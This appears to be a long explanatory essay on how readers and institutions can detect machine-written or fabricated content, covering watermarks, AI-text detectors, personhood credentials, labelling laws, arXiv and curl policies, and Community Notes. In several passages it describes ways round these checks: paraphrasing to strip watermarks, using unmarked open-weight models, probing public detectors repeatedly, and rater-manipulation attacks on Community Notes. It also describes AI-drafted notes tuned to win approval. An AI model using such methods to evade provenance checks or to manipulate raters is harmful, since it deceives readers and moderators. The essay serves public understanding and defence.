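A watermark is a hidden pattern in the content itself, so it can survive a screenshot that would remove a signed record. To mark an image, a program slightly alters its pixels in a way people don't notice, and a matching program reads the pattern back. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) recommend combining watermarks with signed records in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report. The watermark carries an identification number, which a checker can use to find a copy of the signed record in online storage after someone has removed the original. They think this can give highly reliable results, but only if the device that signed the record was secure,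 which ordinary offline cameras are not.

Text watermarks change a language model's choice of words. The model usually has several good candidates for the next word. In one common method, the program uses a secret key to mark half the vocabulary as favoured at each step, and makes the model choose favoured words slightly more often. Ordinary text contains about 50% favoured words. Fewer than one in 50,000 unmarked 200-word texts would contain 65% or more by chance, but about 13% of unmarked 20-word comments would.

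Watermarks are weakest in short posts, where fake customers are most useful to a seller. Young and colleagues write that all text watermarks are vulnerable to attacks such as paraphrasing. Asking a second chatbot to rephrase a marked text replaces many of the words that carried the watermark, which makes it harder to detect.

The seller can also use a model that adds no watermark. Anyone can download the weights of many capable models and run them without the marking step, and no law or agreement among large companies can change copies that people already have. So readers can learn very little from a missing watermark when the seller wants to avoid one. A watermark is good evidence that a certain company's model made the content, but the content may be legitimate information, such as a clinic's opening hours.

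Attackers can also use the marks against honest people, in what Young and colleagues call reversal attacks. Someone who wants to discredit a genuine photo might make a trivial change to it with an AI tool so that it picks up an AI mark. A politician who calls the real picture fake would then have apparent proof. Young and colleagues suggest showing viewers which part of a picture changed, so they can see that the edit was trivial. They also warn that public detection tools help attackers, who can alter a file repeatedly until the tool no longer finds the mark.

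### Detectors of machine-written text

Detectors look for unintended signs of machine writing. The research institute Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of three commercial detectors on passages of about 500 words, 495 written by human authors before ChatGPT and 594 by Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For half of the machine passages, the model had only a short prompt, and for the other half it read five passages by a real author and imitated the style.

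| Error | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged human text | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Missed AI text from a short prompt | 0% | 1% | under 1% |
| Missed AI text imitating an author | 10% | 11% | 18% |
| Missed AI text imitating a scientific author | 25% | 24% | 29% |

These are good results, but how far to trust a flag also depends on how common machine text is. Suppose a site receives 10,000 posts, of which 500 are machine-written imitations. A detector with Originality.ai's error rates would flag 410 of the 500 and 380 of the 9,500 human posts, so nearly half of its flags would be wrong. If half of all posts were machine-written, the same detector would flag 4,100 of them and 200 human posts, and 95% of its flags would be right.

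Pangram and GPTZero flagged no human writing as machine-written in this test, but with 495 passages their actual false-positive rate could still be as high as 0.6%. If 100 of the 10,000 posts were machine-written, a detector that wrongly flagged 0.6% of human posts and missed 10% of machine-written ones would catch 90 machine-written posts and wrongly flag about 60 human ones. Ordinary posts are also much shorter than 500 words, and Epoch AI did not test text that had been edited by hand or run through a paraphrasing tool.

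Even a perfect detector would show only whether a post was machine-written, while the reader wants to know whether the poster exists. Suppose that all the invented customers' posts are machine-written, that a quarter of real customers use a chatbot to write theirs, and that the detector catches 90% of machine text and never flags human writing. A flag then multiplies the odds that a customer is invented by 0.9/0.225, or 4. If half of real customers use a chatbot, the factor falls to 2. Detectors, however accurate they are, will therefore become less useful for finding fabricated sources as more honest people write with AI.

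### One credential per person

A site can limit how many accounts each person has instead of examining posts. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig et al., 2024) proposes a digital credential that lets its holder show that she is a person without revealing who she is. The proposal requires that an issuer give each person at most one credential and that nobody be able to link what she does on different services, even if the services and the issuer work together.

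For example, a government might issue a credential to everyone who has a tax number. When a woman signs up to the joint-pain forum, her phone sends a mathematical proof that she holds a valid credential, without showing the credential. It also sends a pseudonym that is always the same on that forum, so the forum can reject her if she tries to open a second account. Her pseudonym is different on another site, so the two sites can't link her accounts.

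Adler and colleagues argued that AI systems could not obtain personhood credentials on their own, because they could neither pass as a person offline nor break strong cryptography. The offline limit protects the credentials only if issuers check people or documents in the physical world.

In the example of ten accounts making the same claim, a 1% suspicion that one author had written everything cut the likelihood ratio from 58 to 2.9. Credentials would remove most of that suspicion, though the ten people might still have copied one another or all work for the seller. Credentials also limit how many identities one person can hold, which reputation systems and trust networks need.

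Suppose the forum has 1,000 real customers and the seller has invented 9,000 more who always praise the supplement. With the usual rates for real customers, a single post of praise has a likelihood ratio of 1.1. If the forum requires credentials and the seller can obtain only 100 of them, the ratio rises to 5. The increase comes entirely from having fewer fake accounts, since the real customers are as honest as before and the remaining fake ones still always praise the supplement.

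The number of credentials a supplement seller can get depends on how many they can steal or buy. A thief who registers with a stolen credential locks the owner out, because the forum will then reject the owner as a duplicate. People who need money may rent theirs out. At $20 each, 100 credentials would cost $2,000 and 9,000 would cost $180,000, so the price would deter a supplement seller more than a government. Having several issuers gives people a choice and prevents any one issuer from gaining too much power, but it may also let one person hold several credentials.

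Privacy makes abuse harder to detect. Because nobody can link pseudonyms across sites, a renter can use the same 100 credentials on a thousand sites, and a ban on one has no effect on the others. An honest person also can't carry her good record between sites unless she chooses to reveal the connection.

Some people, such as those without identity documents or a suitable device, would have no credential. Others may avoid applying because they don't trust the issuer's promise of privacy, especially where criticising the government is dangerous. Adler and colleagues list equal access, free expression, checks on the power of issuers, and resistance to attack as the main things designers have to get right.

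Parts of such a system already existed in 2024. Adler and colleagues point to British Columbia's Person Credential and the EU's work on digital identity wallets. Estonia's national identity card does not qualify because it identifies the person using it. World ID, launched in 2023, gives people a credential after scanning their irises. There is still no good public evidence on whether any of these has reduced fake accounts on a large platform.

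### What platforms and the law require

Marks in a file help ordinary readers only if the platform showing the file reads the marks and displays a label. For several years labelling was voluntary. In October 2025 the news site Indicator posted 516 AI images and videos on five platforms that had promised to label such content, and the platforms correctly labelled 169. In March 2026 Indicator repeated the test with more than 200 items. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third, while Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images.

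The platforms sometimes failed because companies mark their images in different ways. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, notes that Instagram recognised some images from Meta's own AI tool while LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. These were also easy cases, since Indicator used well-known tools and did not try to hide anything. Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe* examined false posts that people had spread, and found a visible label on only 16.5% of those with AI-generated images or video.

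Article 50 of the EU's AI Act makes some of this compulsory and took effect on 2 August 2026 for most of the systems it covers. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed two parts. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, companies whose generative systems were already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to mark their output, and the rules on making watermark detection work across systems apply from 2 February 2027. The law firm Cobalt notes that content already in circulation before August needs no mark.

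Under Article 50, companies that make generative AI systems must put machine-readable marks in the output. Those who use the systems to publish deepfakes must label them visibly, and chatbots must tell people that they are talking to a machine. The European Commission's *Safer and more transparent AI* (2026) puts the maximum fine for companies at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

Text needs a visible label only if it informs the public on a matter of public interest and no human has reviewed it or taken editorial control. The clinic manager who checks her chatbot's page is therefore exempt, which seems right because the clinic takes responsibility for it. But the same exemption could cover articles by the invented Iranian journalists, since real editors accepted and published them.

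California passed its AI Transparency Act in 2024, and a later amendment moved its starting date from 1 January to 2 August 2026 (Orrick, *California delays its AI Transparency Act and passes new content laws*, 2025). A second amendment, SB 1000, took effect on 30 September 2026. *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) summarises its changes. The law now applies to any generative system that Californians can publicly use, not only those with more than a million monthly users. Companies no longer have to offer users a visible label, but they must still put a hidden mark in images, video and audio that names the company and the system and is extremely hard to remove, where this is technically feasible. They must also offer a free tool that reads the mark, but may limit access to prevent misuse, which could help against attackers who use such tools for practice.

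California's AI transparency law requires large platforms to make provenance information available to users from January 2027, and makers of cameras and other recording devices to support it from 2028 (Office of Senator Josh Becker, *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1*, 2026). The law's hidden-mark rule doesn't cover text, so it doesn't apply to invented testimonials on a forum.

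Early compliance was poor. In August 2026 Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS looked at 13 large providers of AI tools. Seven appeared to have no public detection tool, and only one of the others had a tool that recognised every test image made by its own AI. RMIT's *The Repost* (2026) points out that European law requires AI companies to make their watermarks readable, but social media platforms might not look for every kind of mark, so users may have to check for themselves.

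### Whether there is a duty to label

Legislators have mostly defended these rules by pointing to fraud and misinformation. The philosopher Sarah Fisher offers a more general defence in *Something AI Should Tell You*, where she argues that social media platforms should enforce a duty to label synthetic content, by which she means anything a generative AI system produced. This category is broader than synthetic testimony, since it includes accurate text that a person has checked.

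Fisher argues for labels partly because they would help people form true beliefs. She holds that synthetic content is often less accurate than other content, especially in pictures and sound, and more convincing when it is wrong. Photographs used to be realistic and broadly accurate, while drawings could be inaccurate but didn't look real. AI images can be both realistic and inaccurate. She also argues that language models make different mistakes from people, such as citing articles that don't exist, so readers need to check their output differently. Labels would let readers focus their doubts on the riskiest content and keep trusting the rest.

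Fisher also argues from the value of human expression. People admire a novel partly for its author's imagination and skill, and respect opinions partly because a person holds them. If bots call for a change to the voting system, readers may discount the demand because bots don't get a vote. Finally, assertion works because speakers generally try to be sincere. Fisher worries that large amounts of unlabelled machine speech could weaken the expectation of sincerity, though she calls this risk speculative.

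Fisher answers several objections to labels for AI content. To the objection that people lie too, she replies that readers have long experience of judging human motives and much less of judging a language model's errors. To the objection that labels would spoil some jokes, she replies that, on grounds of accuracy, only content that a reasonable person could take for real needs one in principle. She accepts that the argument from accuracy is weaker for text, because developers of search and customer service tools have good reason to make their models accurate. Dolezal and colleagues found no link between AI text and false statements in their sample of websites, which supports her concession.

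Fisher also worries that people may trust labels more than they should. If a platform has equal numbers of real and AI-made pictures and labels 67% of the AI ones, as LinkedIn and Pinterest did in March, a quarter of the unlabelled pictures are still AI-made. At Instagram's rate of 14%, 46% are. A user who assumes every unlabelled picture is real would then be wrong nearly half the time, and may have been more careful before the labels appeared. She thinks researchers need to find out how people respond to labels, and that the case for labelling depends partly on the answer.

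Another problem is that the label shows whether a machine made something, while a reader judging testimony needs to know whether anyone takes responsibility for it. Fisher partly agrees, and sees no reason to label a chatbot's text that a person posts and adopts as her own. Nobody can adopt the words of the seller's invented nurse, because she doesn't exist, and if the seller wrote her posts by hand, they would need no label. It would be more useful for the forum's readers to know that somebody had confirmed the nurse was real and would remove her posts if she turned out not to be.

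## Gatekeeping, spot checks and the cost of publishing

A seller can invent nurses faster than anyone can confirm they are real. Institutions that publish other people's work had the same problem in 2025 and 2026, when machine-written submissions multiplied and their checkers, many of them volunteers, could not keep up. Several changed their rules on who may publish and how much.

### Four new rules at arXiv

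arXiv is a free server where researchers, mainly in physics, mathematics and computer science, post papers before peer review. On 31 October 2025 it announced that it would take computer science review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had peer-reviewed and accepted them (*Attention Authors* (2025)). It had complained that many were "little more than annotated bibliographies", according to 404 Media. Authors must now send proof of acceptance, The Decoder reports, so referees elsewhere do the checking.

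Since 21 January 2026, first-time submitters to arXiv have needed an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field. Before that, a university email address was enough. The astronomer Ralph Wijers linked the change to a rise in fraudulent submissions (Jones, 2026). The rule makes arXiv a small trust network that starts from its existing authors, so it shuts out honest people who have no contacts among them. In *Open Letter* (2026), an independent researcher complains that arXiv refused to make an exception even after learning of the researcher's disability.

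In May 2026 arXiv said it would suspend authors for a year if they submitted unchecked output from a language model. Its scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier (2026) that a suspension requires "incontrovertible evidence", such as citations to papers that don't exist. After the year, some authors' first submissions, typically three papers, must already have passed peer review. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* cites a study that found nearly 150,000 invented references in papers posted on four preprint servers in 2025. Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity, doubts that punishment can work on this scale. The penalty could also hit the wrong people, since Sigurðsson says outsiders have listed whole research collaborations as authors without telling them.

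arXiv's broadest rule, which took effect on 1 October 2026, limits each submitter to two papers a month and three under consideration at once. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, along with almost 9,000 support requests in the later month. According to Gault (2026), a small proportion of authors were taking up so much of the moderators' time that other people's papers could wait for days or weeks.

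In the first month of the cap, submissions rose to a record 42,152 (Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026)). October has one more day than September, so the daily rate rose by only about 1%, compared with an average of nearly 3% a month over the previous two years. The slower growth could be an effect of the cap or ordinary variation. The total does not measure whether honest authors now wait less, which was the purpose of the rule.

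The cap applies to whoever submits the paper, so telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around it by having co-authors take turns submitting. Avasthi (2026) objects that arXiv is letting its volunteers' available hours set the pace of science, and that even rejected papers count toward an author's limit. A fast, careful researcher now has the same limit as someone who submits junk.

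### Wikipedia's shortcut for deletion

English Wikipedia lets nearly anyone write, and its editors check the work afterwards. They normally discuss a doubtful article for about seven days before deleting it, far longer than a chatbot needs to write one. In August 2025 they agreed to let administrators delete pages without that discussion if a language model had plainly written them and no person had reviewed them.

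To apply the rule, an administrator needs specific signs, such as a sentence addressed to the chatbot's user or references to books that don't exist. An article that merely sounds machine-written doesn't qualify, which protects human authors with a stiff style. But a fabricator can avoid the rule by proofreading the page once before posting it. The rule saves editors time on careless submissions, but they must judge careful ones as before.

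### How curl stopped paying for reports

curl is a free program for transferring data, with perhaps 30 billion installations. From April 2019 its maintainers offered rewards for reports of security flaws, which brought them 87 real flaws for just over $100,000. Daniel Stenberg, who founded the project, says that more than 15% of reports used to describe a real vulnerability, but that the share fell below 5% in 2025. The maintainers therefore had to read more than twenty reports to find one real flaw, instead of six or seven.

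Stenberg first asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. He then banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day, and public shaming helped only somewhat (LWN). The project ended the rewards on 31 January 2026.

Reports dropped sharply at first. In March the project returned to HackerOne, the reporting platform it had left in January, but still paid nothing for reports. The number of reports then doubled, while the share describing real vulnerabilities recovered to about 15%, according to daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*. By October Stenberg wrote that invented reports had practically disappeared.

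The end of the rewards may not be the only reason for the improvement, because AI tools also became much better at finding real flaws in the same months. Ruby, Node and Rails also paid for reports but saw no comparable flood in 2025, so money alone doesn't explain curl's trouble.

Accurate reports didn't reduce the workload. The curl team took no reports in July 2026 (linux.org.ru, *curl возобновляет приём отчётов об уязвимостях после месячного перерыва*, 2026). For several days in October it received about ten reports a day, and it also limited each contributor to two open proposals for code changes (Stenberg, *Daniel's week*, 24 October 2026). Since 26 October it has asked people to report all but the most serious flaws in public, so that anyone can help assess them (Stenberg, *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, 2026).

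Many reports now include a small program that triggers the flaw, so a maintainer can run it and see the result without trusting the sender. Someone reading a customer's testimonial that her knees feel better has no similar way to check it.

### Deposits and spot checks

A forum that can't check everything can make false posts expensive. Suppose it asks for a refundable deposit $D$ with each review and checks a random share $q$ of the reviews, perhaps by asking for a receipt and telephoning the customer. If the customer turns out to be invented, the forum deletes the review before it earns anything and keeps the deposit. A fake that escapes checking is worth $G$ to the seller, whose expected profit is

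$$(1-q)\,G - q\,D.$$

This is negative when $D > G(1-q)/q$. The table shows the deposit at which the profit falls to zero if a fake review is worth $20. Its last column shows what an honest customer loses on average if the checkers wrongly reject 2% of the genuine reviews they examine.

| Share of reviews checked | Deposit needed | Average loss to an honest customer |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1,980 | 40 cents |
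| 5% | $380 | 38 cents |
| 20% | $80 | 32 cents |
| 50% | $20 | 20 cents |

Posting more fakes doesn't help the seller, because each one loses money on average. The honest customer's average loss is small at every checking rate, but she must have the money up front. A pensioner who only wants to help strangers is unlikely to lock up $380 to do it. People with little cash or nothing to gain from posting would stop posting first.

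Even so, the forum might be better off. If the deposit drives away all 9,000 fakes and 900 of the 1,000 real customers, each of the remaining 100 reviews has a likelihood ratio of 9 instead of 1.1. Four such reviews, if independent, provide about as much evidence as 100 independent reviews did before. But the reviews would then come only from people with $380 to spare, whose knees and treatments may differ from other people's.

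The deposit also has to rise with the value of the lie. If a government would pay $10,000 for a false post, checking 5% of posts would require a deposit of $190,000, which would exclude nearly every honest person. If the checks catch only half of the fakes they examine, the $380 deposit rises to $780. The checks work best on questions that are easy to answer, such as whether a customer exists, and they don't catch real customers who are mistaken.

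Charging $20 for every review would remove the profit from a fake worth $20 without any checks, but an honest customer would lose the whole $20 instead of 40 cents on average. Stenberg decided against charging people to report flaws in curl because international payments are a burden to manage and a fee would put off some people who had found real flaws.

arXiv's suspension works like a deposit that authors pay in access instead of money. Losing a year on arXiv would cost a working physicist a great deal, and would cost someone with a disposable name nothing. It can therefore deter fabricators only if names are hard to replace, which is what the endorsement rule provides. The monthly cap depends on endorsement in the same way. Without it, someone with 100 papers to post could register 50 names.

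### Lists of approved sources

Another way to reduce the amount of checking is to judge a source once and publish the verdict. Wikipedia's editors keep a list of sources they have often argued about, with a rating for each, so they needn't repeat the argument whenever someone cites one. An AI search tool can use such a list to choose what it retrieves, and ranking sites with editors above sites where anyone can post helped the tools that recommend products.

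Suppose one site in 200 on a list belongs to a fabricator and the rest have the usual hit rate of 0.9 and false-alarm rate of 0.1. A report from a listed site then has a likelihood ratio of 8.6, compared with 1.1 for a report from a forum where nine posters in ten are fake. Checking the list takes readers little work, and few other safeguards help them as much for the same effort.

Gatekeeping disadvantages careful sources that are not on the approved list. A new site with the same error rates as the approved ones will have few readers, and so little chance to show editors that it deserves a place. Approved sources keep their places partly because they were there first. AI tools strengthen this effect because someone who reads a generated answer sees only the sources the tool selected, while someone who searches the web can scroll past the famous names.

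A place on the list also makes a site worth buying. The technology site CNET had a good reputation among Wikipedia's editors when the marketing company Red Ventures bought it in 2020. From November 2022 CNET published 77 machine-written articles, mostly on personal finance, and later corrected more than half of them. Wikipedia's editors eventually downgraded the site and now rate it as reliable before the sale and unreliable from November 2022.

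Dating the verdict is a good repair because it keeps the old articles usable, but it comes after the damage. Until the editors act, readers give the new owner's claims a ratio of 9, although the owner may make them whether or not they are true. Readers would have given the same claims almost no weight on an open forum full of fakes. Captured sites do the most harm on subjects that no other listed site covers, because nothing on the list contradicts them.

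### Harris on moderation that backfires

Platforms can also remove or label individual posts they judge to be false. Harris's *Misinformation, Content Moderation, and Epistemology* (2024) compares this to how governments treat counterfeit money. During the Second World War, Nazi Germany planned to drop forged banknotes on Britain, which would have made people doubt the real ones. Governments destroy forged notes to protect the value of genuine ones, without expecting shoppers to become experts, and it seems natural for platforms to remove misinformation for the same reason.

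Harris thinks the comparison hides several dangers. Moderators can't catch everything, and many people don't trust them. Someone who believes that moderators hide the truth may take a post's removal as a sign that it was right. Warnings can also make people doubt accurate reports. Harris gives the extreme case of Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese intelligence officer who went on fighting the Second World War on a Philippine island for almost thirty years after it ended. Search parties left newspapers and family photographs for him, and his brother called to him through a microphone. Onoda's training had taught him to expect fakes, so he dismissed all of this evidence.

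His other objection is that moderation distorts social evidence, meaning what readers learn from other people's reactions. Ten independent posters who agree are normally strong evidence. But if moderators delete every denial and the discussion runs until ten posts remain, all ten will support the claim whether it is true or false, so their agreement is not evidence for it. Readers can learn only from the moderators' decision, and those who distrust the moderators learn nothing.

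Harris still thinks platforms should moderate. They already use ranking programs to decide what spreads, so they can't avoid shaping the evidence. Moderation can reduce all three harms he attributes to misinformation (false belief, excessive doubt and weaker evidence). He also thinks the tampering objection has limited force, because people are already bad at judging how much other people's reactions are worth.

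Harris wants moderation that helps users judge for themselves and gives them a part in it. Platforms could, for instance, improve the quality of the social evidence that users see and help them look up a source's track record. Such help adds information without removing the post, so a user who distrusts the platform can still weigh the evidence. It also requires more judgement from users than removing posts does, and Harris himself thinks many of them have trouble with that.

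### Community Notes

Community Notes on X, formerly Twitter, is the best-known system that gives users this role. Contributors write short notes that add context to a post, and other contributors rate whether each note is helpful. X shows a note publicly only if people who usually disagree with one another rate it as helpful.

X publishes the program that decides this. In its basic form, it predicts the rating that rater $u$ gives to note $n$ (1 for helpful, 0 for unhelpful) as

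$$\mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average rating and $i_u$ is how generous the rater is. The program works out a scale from the ratings alone and places each rater at $f_u$ and each note at $f_n$ on it. Raters who tend to agree end up close together, and the scale often resembles political left and right. The product $f_u f_n$ is the part of a rating that comes from shared viewpoint. The note's helpfulness apart from viewpoint is $i_n$, and a note normally needs an $i_n$ of about 0.4 to appear.

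For example, let $\mu$ be 0.3, with raters on one side at $+1$, raters on the other at $-1$, and nobody unusually generous. All 100 raters on the first side approve one note, and none of the five on the second do. It has 95% support, but the best fit is $f_n = 0.5$ and $i_n = 0.2$, so it fails. Eight of ten raters on each side approve another note. It has only 80% support, but $f_n$ is 0 and $i_n$ is 0.5, so X shows it. These figures leave out a correction that keeps the estimates small.

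Requiring approval from both political sides is a test of independence. People with the same politics often fail it because they like the same notes whether or not the notes are accurate. Suppose a note embarrasses the right. Left-wing raters might approve it 80% of the time if it is accurate and 70% if it isn't, so their approval is only 1.1 times as likely when the note is accurate. If right-wing raters approve it 40% of the time when it is accurate and 5% when it isn't, their approval is 8 times as likely when it is accurate. Requiring both sides ensures that the more informative one is included. But the test removes only the dependence that the scale measures, and a mistake that both sides share will pass.

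The notes that pass seem to be accurate, at least on some subjects. Allen and colleagues (2024) reported in the medical journal *JAMA* that 97.5% of the 205 notes they checked on COVID-19 vaccines were entirely correct. But the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas, a research group, reported in 2025 that more than 90% of the notes people had written had never been shown on X. Many of those were presumably poor, but an accurate note on a divisive subject may also fail to win over both sides.

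Notes also arrive late, because ratings take time to collect. Slaughter and colleagues (2025) found in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* that reposts fell by about 46% once a note appeared, but by only about 12% over a post's whole life, because most of the spreading had already happened.

An operator can attack the system by joining one side. In the example of the note with 80% support, ten more accounts with the second side's rating history could reject it. That side's approval would drop from 80% to 40%, $i_n$ would fall to 0.3, and the note would disappear. Truong and colleagues (2025) tested such attacks on simulated data in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* and found that 5% to 20% of raters could suppress helpful notes of their choosing. X has required contributors to have a verified phone number and an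 account at least six months old. This makes such an attack harder, but software can build up a rating history over time as easily as a person can.

In July 2025 X began a trial that let AI programs write notes, while people still decided which ones to show. This could produce notes faster and cover posts that nobody had answered. But it makes raters' time the main limit, as moderators' time is at arXiv and maintainers' time is at curl. Raters who can't check every claim will judge partly by how fair and well sourced a note sounds. A program could draft fifty versions and submit the one most likely, based on past ratings, to appeal to both sides.
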